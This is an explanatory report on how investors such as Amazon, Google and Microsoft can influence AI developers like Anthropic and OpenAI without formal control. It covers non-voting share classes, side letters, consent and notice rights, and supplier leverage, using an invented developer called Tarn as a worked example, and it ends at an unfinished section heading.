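# Side letters, non-voting shares and convertible notes: how investors can influence AI developers without formal control

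## Who decides in an AI company, and what investors normally get

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both have taken very large sums from technology companies that got little or no formal power in return. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, all of it in non-voting stock, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (2026). Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, slightly more than the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's 26%, but the Foundation appoints the board, as Pritchard explains in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). Such investors may still have a good deal of influence through private agreements, loans that can turn into shares, and the computing power they sell to the developer. That influence is hard to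 judge without knowing who normally makes decisions in a company and what investors normally get.

### Shares, boards and charters

A share is a unit of ownership that normally carries a claim on the company's value and a vote. The claim covers dividends, a portion of whatever remains if the owners sell or close the company, and the gain from selling the share. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and the Delaware Code's *§ 212 Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2019) gives each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

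Company charters often give some shares more voting power than others. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows a company to create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, but after the company buys back redeemable stock, at least one share with full voting powers must normally remain. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

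Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a company's board, rather than its shareholders, manages the business or directs the people who do. The board normally acts by majority vote of the directors at a meeting. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, adds that directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, and that a few major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's. The directors and the executives they oversee decide almost everything else, including what to build and when to sell it. Shareholders use their votes mainly to choose directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director at any time, with or without a reason.

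Tarn, an invented AI developer, has 100 million shares. Its founders own 30 million and some investment funds own 20 million, all with one vote each. A cloud provider, which rents Tarn its computers, owns the other 50 million, which are non-voting. The provider therefore owns half of Tarn's value but has no say in who sits on the board. The founders own 30% of the value but cast 60% of the votes (30 million out of 50 million), so they can choose every director. Even if Tarn sold so many more non-voting shares that the founders owned only a tiny part of its value, they would still cast 60% of the votes. The Delaware Court of Chancery made the same point about real companies in *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023), observing that a class of non-voting stock lets insiders keep control whatever their economic stake.

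Shares also differ in who gets paid first. Common shares are the basic kind. Preferred shares come ahead of them for dividends and when the owners sell or wind up the company. Suppose the funds paid $1 billion for their 20 million shares, and a buyer later takes over Tarn for only $2 billion. With common shares, the funds would receive a fifth of the price, or $400 million. With preferred shares on standard start-up terms, they could take back their $1 billion before anyone else received anything. If the price were $20 billion, they would convert to common shares and take $4 billion instead. Preferred shares in start-ups usually carry votes, so when an investor in an AI developer holds preferred stock without a vote, someone chose to exclude it. Textbook accounts such as the University of Miami School of Law's *Preferred stock* list the lack of a vote among the usual features of preferred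 shares, but this describes the bond-like preferred stock of established companies.

These terms belong in the charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code requires the charter to list the classes of stock and the rights attached to each. The charter binds all present and future shareholders. Under the Code, changing it generally takes a board resolution and then a vote of the shareholders entitled to one. The company files the charter with the state, so anyone can read it.

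Unlike the charter, a contract among shareholders binds only the people who sign it. They can change it among themselves, and while the company is private they can generally keep it confidential, so someone who read only the charter would not learn its terms. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the usual agreements in *What are the NVCA Model Legal Documents?*, a guide to the standard templates of American venture capital. An investors' rights agreement gives the larger investors regular financial information and the right to buy into later share sales. A voting agreement commits shareholders to vote in a particular way, for example for whichever director a large investor names. A management rights letter gives one investor access to the company's managers.

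### Control, rights and leverage

Suppose Tarn has finished training a new model. Its safety staff want three more months of testing, but the cloud provider wants the model on sale now. Who decides when to release it?

The board has the legal authority to make the company's decisions, but the founders can replace any director who votes against their wishes. Formal control is the legal power to decide what a company does, usually through a majority of votes or the right to appoint most of the directors. The provider has no formal control.

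The provider may, however, have contractual rights. Suppose its agreement with Tarn entitles it to prompt notice of any change to the release schedule and gives it a consent right, which is a power to block a listed action by withholding consent. If the only listed action is a sale of Tarn to a competitor, the provider will hear about the delay early and can complain, but it cannot stop the delay. If the agreement also listed "any delay of more than sixty days", the provider could block a delay of that length, but it could not pick the launch date or order the testing to end. If Tarn went ahead without consent, the provider's remedy would be to go to court.

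The provider has promised Tarn a further $2 billion when the new model goes on sale, and Tarn has enough cash for two months. Tarn asks for the payment early and the provider declines, as it is entitled to. The board may well conclude that one month of testing is enough. If so, the provider has used leverage, the ability to change a company's decision by granting or withholding something the company needs, without a right to make the decision. Payment schedules like this are not unusual. According to *Model Legal Documents*, published by the National Venture Capital Association, the American industry body, the association's templates now include terms for paying an investment in instalments as a company reaches milestones.

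Leverage depends on the alternatives. If a bank would lend Tarn $2 billion tomorrow, the provider's refusal matters little. The provider also has something to lose, because a developer that runs out of money stops renting computers. An investor can depend heavily on such revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Leverage is also much harder to observe than control or contractual rights. Votes can be counted and contracts sometimes become public in court, but Tarn's minutes might record only that the directors, after discussion, chose to release.

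The three sometimes overlap. A voting agreement is a contract, but one that lets an investor name most of the directors amounts to formal control. Delaware's statutory rules on deals between a company and a "controlling stockholder" cover anyone with a majority of the voting power, anyone with a right "by contract or otherwise" to have their own nominees elected as a majority of the board, and anyone with at least a third of the voting power and managerial authority to match. Leverage on its own never qualifies. Tarn's cloud provider owns half the company and may be able to deprive it of cash, but these rules would not apply to the cloud contract between them.

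Lawyers have also argued over how far a contract may restrict a board's power to manage the company. In 2024 Laster, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, held that the statute giving management to the board prevailed over the market practice of signing such powers away to a shareholder. Delaware has since changed its statute, so the ruling is now mainly of historical interest, but such contracts were common enough for the judge to call the practice a "seemingly irresistible force".

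### Why developers take money from their suppliers

Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of specialized chips, which developers reserve years ahead. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google from April 2026 to July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon over the ten years to April 2036, according to the prospectus (the document a company gives to buyers of its shares) that Lichtenberg read. Together, these minimums average roughly $28 billion a year over those periods.

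Few investors can put in that much money. Daniel Newman, who runs the advisory firm Futurum, told Fortune (2023) that the ability to afford AI at scale would be "limited to a very small number of companies", meaning Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He seems to have been right about the early years. Amazon put about $8 billion into Anthropic in instalments from 2023, according to Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), and as late as March 2025 investors valued the whole company at $61.5 billion.

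A developer that can raise large sums from other investors no longer needs a cloud company's money in the way it did in 2023. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, only $15 billion came from the large cloud companies, which had promised it earlier. Most of the named investors were asset managers, hedge funds, venture firms and state funds such as GIC of Singapore, which co-led the round. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the general public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO) that raised about $91.6 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026).

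An AI developer still needs chips, which a pension fund cannot supply. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, including rival developers in which they have invested. The need for chips probably explains better than the need for money why cloud and chip companies are so often shareholders. For the supplier, an investment helps to secure a very large customer, and part of the cash comes back as orders.

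These suppliers are often rivals too. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon has its own model family, Nova. Both resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Such an investor may want things that an ordinary shareholder would not. This is partly why the FTC, a US competition authority, used an official study to ask the companies how their partnerships affected decisions about new product releases.

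### Why both sides may want the vote left out

Founders have an obvious motive to keep votes from investors, who may one day vote against them, and some founders think more than their own jobs would be at risk. Anthropic has long argued that its safety mission requires insulation from investors, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Formal control of Anthropic rests with its seven co-founders, who hold a single special share through a company of their own, and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest and elect a majority of the directors.

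One reason a company might invest billions of dollars without asking for a vote is competition law. Authorities review mergers because a merger gives one company control of another, and an investor without a vote can argue that it has not gained control. According to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, non-voting preferred stock is the established form for cloud companies' investments in AI developers, and it has historically kept these investments outside formal merger review, though regulators have still paid attention to them.

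Accounting may be another reason for an investor's choice of shares. An investor with significant influence over a company generally has to book a share of that company's profits and losses, and AI developers have made heavy losses. A passive holder can generally book changes in the value of its stake instead. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income outside its ordinary operations in the second quarter of 2026, primarily from its investments in Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the accounting drove the choice of shares or followed from it.

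The investor may also give up very little by forgoing voting rights. Even with full votes, a 14% holder would lose any contest it started at Anthropic because of the co-founders and the trust. If an investor already has leverage as a supplier, votes that cannot win would add little besides regulatory trouble.

### The main relationships in late 2026

The Anthropic percentages below come from its final prospectus. Microsoft's share of OpenAI dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, according to a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026).

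- **Microsoft and OpenAI:** Microsoft owns about 27% and sells OpenAI cloud computing, while the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board.
- **Amazon and Anthropic:** Amazon owns 14.6% without a vote, holds notes that could become more shares, and supplies chips and cloud computing.
- **Google and Anthropic:** Google owns 13.4% without a vote, supplies chips and cloud computing, and competes through Gemini.
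- **The suppliers that bought in November 2026:** AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC paid $26.0 billion for non-voting Anthropic shares, with $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

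## Non-voting shares: what an owner keeps without a vote

According to Anthropic, the seven suppliers that bought its non-voting stock alongside its IPO paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for voting shares. The suppliers probably lost little by not getting a discount, even though voting shares usually trade at a small premium when a company lists both kinds. A non-voting share keeps most of what makes a share valuable, and an ordinary vote at Anthropic can't change much.

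### What the holder keeps

The most important thing an owner keeps without a vote is a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares have the same rights as the Class A shares it sold to the public, except on voting and conversion, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Both classes would therefore receive the same dividend per share. Anthropic expects to pay no dividend "in the foreseeable future" (Vonk, *Anthropic goes public*, 2026), so for now the stake is worth what a buyer will pay for the shares. At the IPO price, Lichtenberg valued Amazon's 1.94 billion shares at about $161 billion and Google's 1.77 billion at about $147 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion.

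Delaware law also gives non-voting shareholders a separate class vote on any charter amendment that would harm the particular rights of their class, whatever the charter says. If the founders of Tarn, the invented developer, wanted to amend the charter to halve the dividends on its non-voting shares, the cloud provider could block the change because it owns all of those shares.

The courts read this protection narrowly. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against non-voting shareholders of Snap and Fox, who had objected when the companies changed their charters to shield officers from some lawsuits. The court held that the class vote covers only rights that the charter gives specifically to that class, and that the ability to sue an officer belongs to shareholders generally. Older Delaware case law also lets a company create a new class that ranks ahead of an existing one without the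 existing class's consent, unless the charter says otherwise. A class vote protects the terms of holders' shares but gives them no say over what the company builds or sells.

Non-voting shareholders can go to court as well. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware lets shareholders sue over that balance if they own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares are listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. The threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so Amazon and Google easily meet it. Winning would be much harder, because the statute protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve.

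A holder can also sell its shares, or threaten to. *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009) models a large, well-informed shareholder whose sale would push down the share price. In this model, the threat of a sale often, though not always, keeps managers closer to shareholders' interests. Such a threat from Amazon isn't very credible, because Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its stake if Anthropic's share price fell by 10%.

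Finally, the company may need more money from the holder, though Anthropic needs it much less since the listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, while Google's remaining conditional financing is $10 billion. Of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in spending commitments, about $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic can pay that without Google's $10 billion, but it will probably have to raise or earn a great deal more for later years.

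### Anthropic's five classes of stock

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other strategic partners | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
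| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, which decide the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |

Founder LLC is the seven co-founders' company. Its single share carries 50.1% of the general vote, however much stock Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg reports that if no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days.

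The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. By a rough count, these shares give them another 10% of the general vote, for a total of about 60%, though their holdings make up about 13% of the company's value. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits. These contracts also give the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes of two charitable shareholders.

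The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board.

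The trust's power lies almost entirely in choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs the University of Texas law school's AI Innovation and Law Program, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

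Class E may matter more than some of the other four classes, although it looks the least important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. According to Rijo, employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, so this vote stays with people who still work at Anthropic or have left without joining a competitor.

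Outside investors have less formal power than they had before the listing. Until then, holders of voting preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, according to the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Now the trust elects four directors, and Founder LLC has enough votes to decide the other three.

### What a buyer of Amazon's shares would get

Class N stock has no votes, but it generally converts to Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its shares to a pension fund, for example, the fund would have one vote per share, so it would have no reason to ask for a discount for the lack of votes.

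The published percentages imply that Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares. Amazon and Google hold 3.71 billion Class N shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which was set up to give money away, holds another 847 million, and the other six suppliers bought about 193 million in November. If nobody else holds Class N shares, about 8.5 billion shares are Class A.

If Amazon sold all its shares to one buyer, the number of Class A shares would rise to about 10.4 billion, and the buyer would own 1.94 billion of them, or 18.6%. Class A as a whole casts 49.9% of the general vote, so the buyer would have about 9.3% of the general vote while owning 14.6% of the company. A buyer who took only $10 billion worth of the shares would get about 0.7% of the vote. If other investors also hold Class N shares, both buyers' shares of the vote would be slightly higher.

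Founder LLC would still outvote a buyer of Amazon's whole stake. But if the co-founders deadlocked, the votes from their special share would be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the buyer would in effect control 18.6% of the total vote. The buyer would also keep its shares after the founders' special share was gone.

A non-voting holder may be able to choose who becomes one of the largest voters in the company. The Federal Reserve recognized this problem at banks in a 2008 policy statement. It accepted non-voting shares that gain votes in a new owner's hands, but only after certain kinds of sale, such as a wide public offering or one in which no buyer gets 2% or more of a voting class. In summarizing its own terms, Anthropic mentions only that the buyer must be unaffiliated.

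### Who gains the missing votes

When one investor gives up its vote, everyone else's vote counts for more. In an ordinary company with 100 shares, 28 of them non-voting, a holder of 10 voting shares owns 10% of the company but casts 10 of the 72 votes, or 13.9%. A majority takes 37 voting shares instead of 51.

At Anthropic the effect is smaller, because the founders' special share fixes their portion of the general vote at 50.1%. Non-voting stock changes only how Class A holders divide the remaining 49.9%. An investor with 1% of Anthropic's stock, all of it Class A, casts about 0.8% of the general vote. If Class N could vote too, that investor would cast 0.5%. The co-founders also gain, because they are large Class A holders. Their combined vote would be about 56% rather than 60% if Class N could vote.

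### How a silent stake changes its holder

A shareholder that never votes or speaks to the company may still behave differently because of what it owns. Suppose a business that brings Anthropic $100 million of profit a year is thinking of moving from Claude to Google's Gemini. If Google wins the customer, Anthropic loses that profit, and Google's 13.4% claim on Anthropic's profits shrinks by $13.4 million a year. Google will usually still want the customer, but a little less than it would without the stake, so it may not cut its price quite as far.

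*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) gives a way to measure this. Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Two firms with 20% and 30% contribute 400 + 900 = 1,300 points. If they merge, the combined firm contributes 50² = 2,500, so the index rises by 1,200. In general, a merger of firms with shares s1 and s2 adds 2 × s1 × s2.

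For a silent stake, O'Brien and Salop's modified index adds β × s1 × s2, where β is the fraction of the rival's profits the holder is entitled to. With β = 0.14 and the same market shares, it adds 0.14 × 20 × 30 = 84 points. For scale, the 2023 American merger guidelines presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points in an already highly concentrated market.

The formula follows from how much weight each firm gives to the other's profits. A firm with a 14% stake in its rival gives the rival's profits a weight of 0.14, while the rival, which owns nothing in return, gives the holder's profits no weight. Multiplying each weight by the product of the two market shares, 600, yields 0.14 × 600 for the holder and zero for the rival. After a full merger, each half of the business gives full weight to the other's profits, which yields 600 for each half.

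The same method shows why the vote matters. Suppose the holder still owned only 14% of the rival but could dictate the rival's decisions. It would have the rival give up $1 of profit to earn 20 cents itself, because its share of the lost dollar would be only 14 cents. In O'Brien and Salop's index, a stake with total control adds (β + 1/β) × s1 × s2, or about 4,370 points here, more than three times the effect of a full merger. Taking away the vote, if it really removes control, therefore eliminates most of the danger to competition but leaves a small part that no voting restriction can address.

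The 84 points are an illustration, not a measurement of the AI market. The index assumes that firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and that the holder's managers care about the value of its investments. A Gemini salesperson whose bonus depends on Gemini sales may never think about Google's Anthropic shares. Google also sells cloud services to Anthropic and takes a fee when it resells Claude, and this income may affect its behaviour more than the shares do. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry into such partnerships as FTC chair, told Axios in the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reported.

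Weaker rivalry could benefit safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI developers that can move faster by skimping on safety, and finds that they take more risks the more they mind a rival winning. A developer that owns part of its rival should mind that rival winning somewhat less. Nobody seems to have tested whether a 13% stake is large enough to matter.

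### Earlier cases

In 1997 Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting preferred stock in Apple, which was nearly out of money, and later converted it into about 18 million ordinary shares. In the same deal, Microsoft promised to keep making Office for the Mac for five years, and Apple made Internet Explorer its default browser. In 1999 the judge in the US government's case against Microsoft found that the company had threatened to cancel Mac Office to get its way on the browser. Microsoft's lack of a vote made no difference because Apple needed the software.

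The cryptocurrency exchange FTX put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022 for a non-voting stake of about 8%. After FTX collapsed, control of the shares passed to its bankruptcy estate, which had to repay creditors. The estate had no votes to use or bargain with, so it sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. An arm of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was the largest buyer in the first round of sales. CNBC reported that Anthropic ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds, so the estate was not entirely free to choose its buyers.

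Court filings that *The New York Times* obtained in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no votes, board seats or board observer (someone who attends board meetings without voting). It had invested a little over $3 billion. By the time of the listing it had invested about ten times as much, but its stake had fallen to 13.4% because Anthropic's valuation had risen so much and the company had sold stock to many others. Some kind of ceiling still applied in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Google would have received a note in place of some shares if its purchase had pushed it past an agreed threshold.

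Meta's purchase of a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, for about $14.3 billion in June 2025, had much larger effects. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI laboratory but stayed on Scale's board. Scale supplied training data to several AI developers, and Reuters soon reported that Google, its largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale. Rivals did not want a supplier so close to Meta to see their research plans, and Meta's lack of a vote is unlikely to have reassured them much. In July Scale laid off about 14% of its staff.

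### Is it a fair bargain?

The best-known defence of non-voting stock is law professor Dorothy Lund's *Nonvoting Shares and Efficient Corporate Governance* (2019). Voting well takes time and knowledge, and many shareholders have little reason to bother. A small investor's vote almost never decides anything, and an index fund that researches a company shares the benefit with every competing fund that owns the same stock. Lund argues that such investors would do better with a slightly cheaper share that has no vote. Investors who want to study the company could buy the voting shares, so better-informed people would make the decisions.

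Critics reply that companies mostly use non-voting stock to protect insiders. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) shows how it lets founders keep control as their stake shrinks. A founder with 2% of the shares bears only 2% of the loss from a bad decision but may enjoy all of its private benefits, such as a higher salary or a favourite project. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, their combined share of the company would fall from about 13% to under 3%, and they would still control the general vote. The pledge also makes it less likely that they want that control for the money.

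Share prices do not settle the argument. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, looked at technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with more than one class of stock beat similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can probably demand better terms, so their shares might have done just as well with ordinary votes.

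Lund's argument fits Anthropic badly. Anthropic's small investors have votes, while Amazon and Google, which know far more about AI and about Anthropic's business, have none. But in Lund's argument, informed voters want the company to become more valuable, and a supplier that is also a rival may want higher chip prices or a slower competitor. The best reason to deny such investors a vote is that their interests conflict with the company's. Critics who want one vote per share would have to accept Amazon and Google casting 28% of the votes at Anthropic.

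## Side letters: the rights an investor can hold by contract

An investor that gives up its vote can still bargain for rights by contract. A side letter is a private agreement giving one investor rights that are not in the company's charter or in the terms all investors share. It might let the investor read board papers, hear early about a sale of the company, or block a large loan. The company and the investor usually sign it on the day the investment closes. Other shareholders may never see it unless their lawyers ask for it.

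### How side letters fit with the other agreements

A side letter gives one investor rights it negotiated for itself, in addition to those in the voting agreement and the investors' rights agreement that the main investors sign. According to Morrison Foerster's *Maintaining the Balance of Power in Venture-Backed Startups* (2024), a large investor that joins late often takes its extra rights in a side letter because the company would otherwise have to ask earlier investors to approve an amendment. The paper also notes that managers sometimes push to move investors' vetoes from the charter into a contract because the charter is public.

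Rights in a side letter are also harder to take away than rights in an agreement that all investors share. Under NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), the American venture industry's template, the company and a set majority of investors can change most terms for everyone, including investors who object, if the change treats all investors alike. But they need an investor's consent to change a clause that names that investor. A side letter gives similar protection, because the company would normally need the investor's signature to amend it.

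Most of the rights in the template end when the company goes public. The parties can agree otherwise, and a cloud company investing billions will negotiate its own terms. The standard wording is still a good guide to what investors ask for and what companies refuse.

### Information and board observers

The template gives information rights to "major investors", meaning those who own more than an agreed number of shares. They receive regular financial statements and the annual budget. They can also visit the company, examine its books and question its officers, at their own expense. The company can withhold trade secrets, and the board can refuse inspection to a competitor.

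The template's definition of a competitor leaves out financial firms that own less than 20% of a rival and can't name any of its directors, so an ordinary venture fund keeps its access. The exemption doesn't cover a technology company with its own AI models, and the drafters advise caution with "strategic investors that may in fact compete". Under these terms, Anthropic could refuse to let Google inspect its books unless the agreement named Google in the blank space the template provides for exceptions.

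Delaware law separately lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, but the template has investors waive that right until the company goes public. A smaller investor can then get little more than a count of the company's shares, on request, once a quarter.

The template also has an optional clause that lets an investor send a board observer while it owns an agreed number of shares. The observer receives the board's papers but must keep them confidential. The company can exclude the observer to protect legal advice or trade secrets, to avoid a competitive disadvantage, or where the investor has a conflict of interest. If the investor is a cloud provider that also sells AI models, the company could use these grounds to exclude the observer from discussions of chip purchases, pricing and unreleased models, which are probably what the provider most wants to hear about.

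Observers can influence a board by speaking, if the directors let them, and by reporting back to an investor that has leverage. They generally don't owe the company directors' duties. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), an American appeals court held that two observers did not share directors' liability for misleading share-sale documents, partly because they could not vote and shareholders could not remove them. Microsoft took an observer seat at OpenAI in late 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

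### Consultation

The most common side letter is the management rights letter. NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020), the standard version, entitles an investor with no director on the board to advise managers on "significant business issues", including the annual operating plan, and to meet them regularly. Managers have to listen to the advice but don't have to follow it. The investor also receives the board's papers and may address the board about any concerns.

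Venture funds ask for this letter because of pension law. If an American pension plan invests in a fund, the fund's managers normally become subject to strict rules on handling pension money. A fund can avoid these rules if at least half of its assets are in companies where it has a contractual right to take a substantial part in management or substantially influence it, and if it uses such a right with at least one company every year. A fund therefore wants to show regulators that it has influence, while a cloud company worried about merger review would prefer to show that it has none. The wording of a consultation right may reflect either of these concerns more than how much the investor expects managers to listen.

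### Consent over listed actions

A consent right applies when the company plans something on an agreed list, such as borrowing above a certain amount, selling important technology or issuing shares that rank ahead of existing ones.

An investor can use a veto more freely if it holds the veto itself than if a director it chose holds it. According to Morrison Foerster, the standard investors' rights agreement gives the veto to the director. Directors owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, so they can't properly block a bank loan just because their investor would like to make the loan instead. An investor with its own contractual veto generally can block the loan for that reason, as long as it doesn't control the company, which helps explain why more aggressive investors ask for one. An investor with no director, like Google at Anthropic, could only use a veto of its own.

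Companies can limit an investor's consent rights by keeping the list of covered decisions short and setting high thresholds. They can also specify that the investor may not refuse consent unreasonably, or that silence for ten days counts as consent.

### Later share sales and a sale of the company

The right to join later rounds lets investors keep their percentage of the company. Suppose Tarn, the invented AI developer, has 100 million shares and its cloud provider owns half of them. If Tarn wants to issue 20 million more, under the template it must offer the provider 10 million and give it 20 days to decide. If the provider declines, its stake falls from 50% to 41.7%. If it accepts, it can also bid for shares that other major investors turn down.

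A majority of the major investors can waive the right for all of them, which weakens it. According to the drafters' notes, the parties often do waive it and negotiate how to divide the new shares, using the right as a bargaining position. It also doesn't apply to the shares a company sells in its IPO.

The weakest right an investor can hold over a sale of the whole company is notice. The template requires the company to share draft terms with the investors through their lawyer from the moment it starts considering a sale. An investor can use the time to prepare a bid or raise objections, but it can't stop the sale. Parties other than investors can also hold notice rights. Anthropic's charter of September 2026, as loops describes it, required Anthropic to notify the Long-Term Benefit Trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

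A right of first refusal is much stronger, since the holder can buy the company by matching another bidder's offer. It can deter others from bidding, because few will spend months valuing a company that the holder can then buy at the price they offer. A company that has to give an investor some right of this kind might instead offer a right of first negotiation, under which the two sides talk for a few weeks before the company approaches anyone else.

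### Most-favoured terms and exclusivity

A most-favoured clause entitles an investor to any better terms the company later gives to someone else. If Tarn granted a chipmaker an observer seat, the cloud provider could demand one too. Because side letters are private, the clause is of little use unless the company must also disclose new ones. Companies usually try to limit the clause to terms given to investors who put in a similar amount, and to exclude commercial terms such as chip prices. The clause can also help the company negotiate, because Tarn can tell the chipmaker that it would have to give the cloud provider the same concession.

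Exclusivity is a promise to deal with only one partner, for example to rent computers from a single cloud provider. It usually belongs in the commercial contract rather than the side letter. FTC staff found both exclusivity and consultation rights in the AI partnerships they studied. A developer's best defences are a short term and an exception for capacity the partner can't supply. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. It accepted a right of first refusal over new capacity in place of exclusivity in January 2025, and gave up that right in October 2025, by which time OpenAI's alternatives had improved a great deal.

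### Limits on the investor

Some side letters protect the company from the investor. In a standstill, the investor promises that for a set period it will not raise its stake above a certain level, seek board seats or attempt a takeover. An ownership cap limits only the size of the stake. The investor tries to negotiate exceptions to these limits, such as the freedom to bid if a rival bids first.

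The template has an optional clause that bars a foreign investor from holding more than 10% of the votes or having a board observer unless the board approves. Either can bring an investment within the US government's review of foreign deals, so a foreign investor may sign a side letter just to give up rights that other investors receive.

Google's 15% cap at Anthropic was a limit of this kind. Rijo found a 12% cap on Amazon among the exhibits to Anthropic's October 2026 filing. Amazon owned 14.6% after the IPO, so the cap can't cover all its shares. The cap probably limits how far Amazon can raise its stake by converting its notes.

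### Two rights in a cash shortage

Suppose Tarn's cloud provider has no votes but holds a side letter that gives it two rights. Tarn must give it 30 days' notice before agreeing to sell the company, and must get its consent before taking on more than $200 million of senior debt, which is debt that a company repays before its other debts. Tarn has $1.5 billion in the bank and is losing $500 million a month, so it will run out of cash in three months.

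A bank offers to lend Tarn $3 billion if it can be first in line for repayment. Tarn asks the provider for consent, and the provider refuses. Tarn could borrow anyway and argue in court later, but the bank's lawyers will ask Tarn to confirm that the loan breaks no other contract. A bank that lends despite knowing of a breach may be sued too. The refusal will probably stop the loan without anyone going to court.

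Tarn doesn't need consent to sell shares. But finding buyers would take weeks, and they would want a low price from a company about to run out of money. Meanwhile, a rival offers to buy Tarn. The provider can't block the sale, but the 30 days' notice costs Tarn $500 million, a third of its remaining cash. The provider also now knows that Tarn has a buyer, and it can make its own offer before the 30 days are up.

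The provider offers to lend Tarn the $3 billion itself, through notes that can turn into shares, if Tarn agrees to rent all its computers from the provider for five years. Tarn's board may well accept. The provider cannot order Tarn to sign this contract, but it can use its consent right to block the cheapest alternative, and it knows when to make an offer because of its notice right.

If Tarn had had eighteen months of cash, it could have turned to shareholders in good time, and the consent right would have mattered much less. The provider is also taking a risk, because if Tarn collapses, it loses a large customer and its shares rank behind the claims of every lender. Tarn's directors might therefore hold out, expecting the provider to consent. Their position would have been stronger if they had negotiated an exception in advance, such as a requirement that the provider match a bank's offer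 within ten days or lose its veto.

### Anthropic's unpublished list

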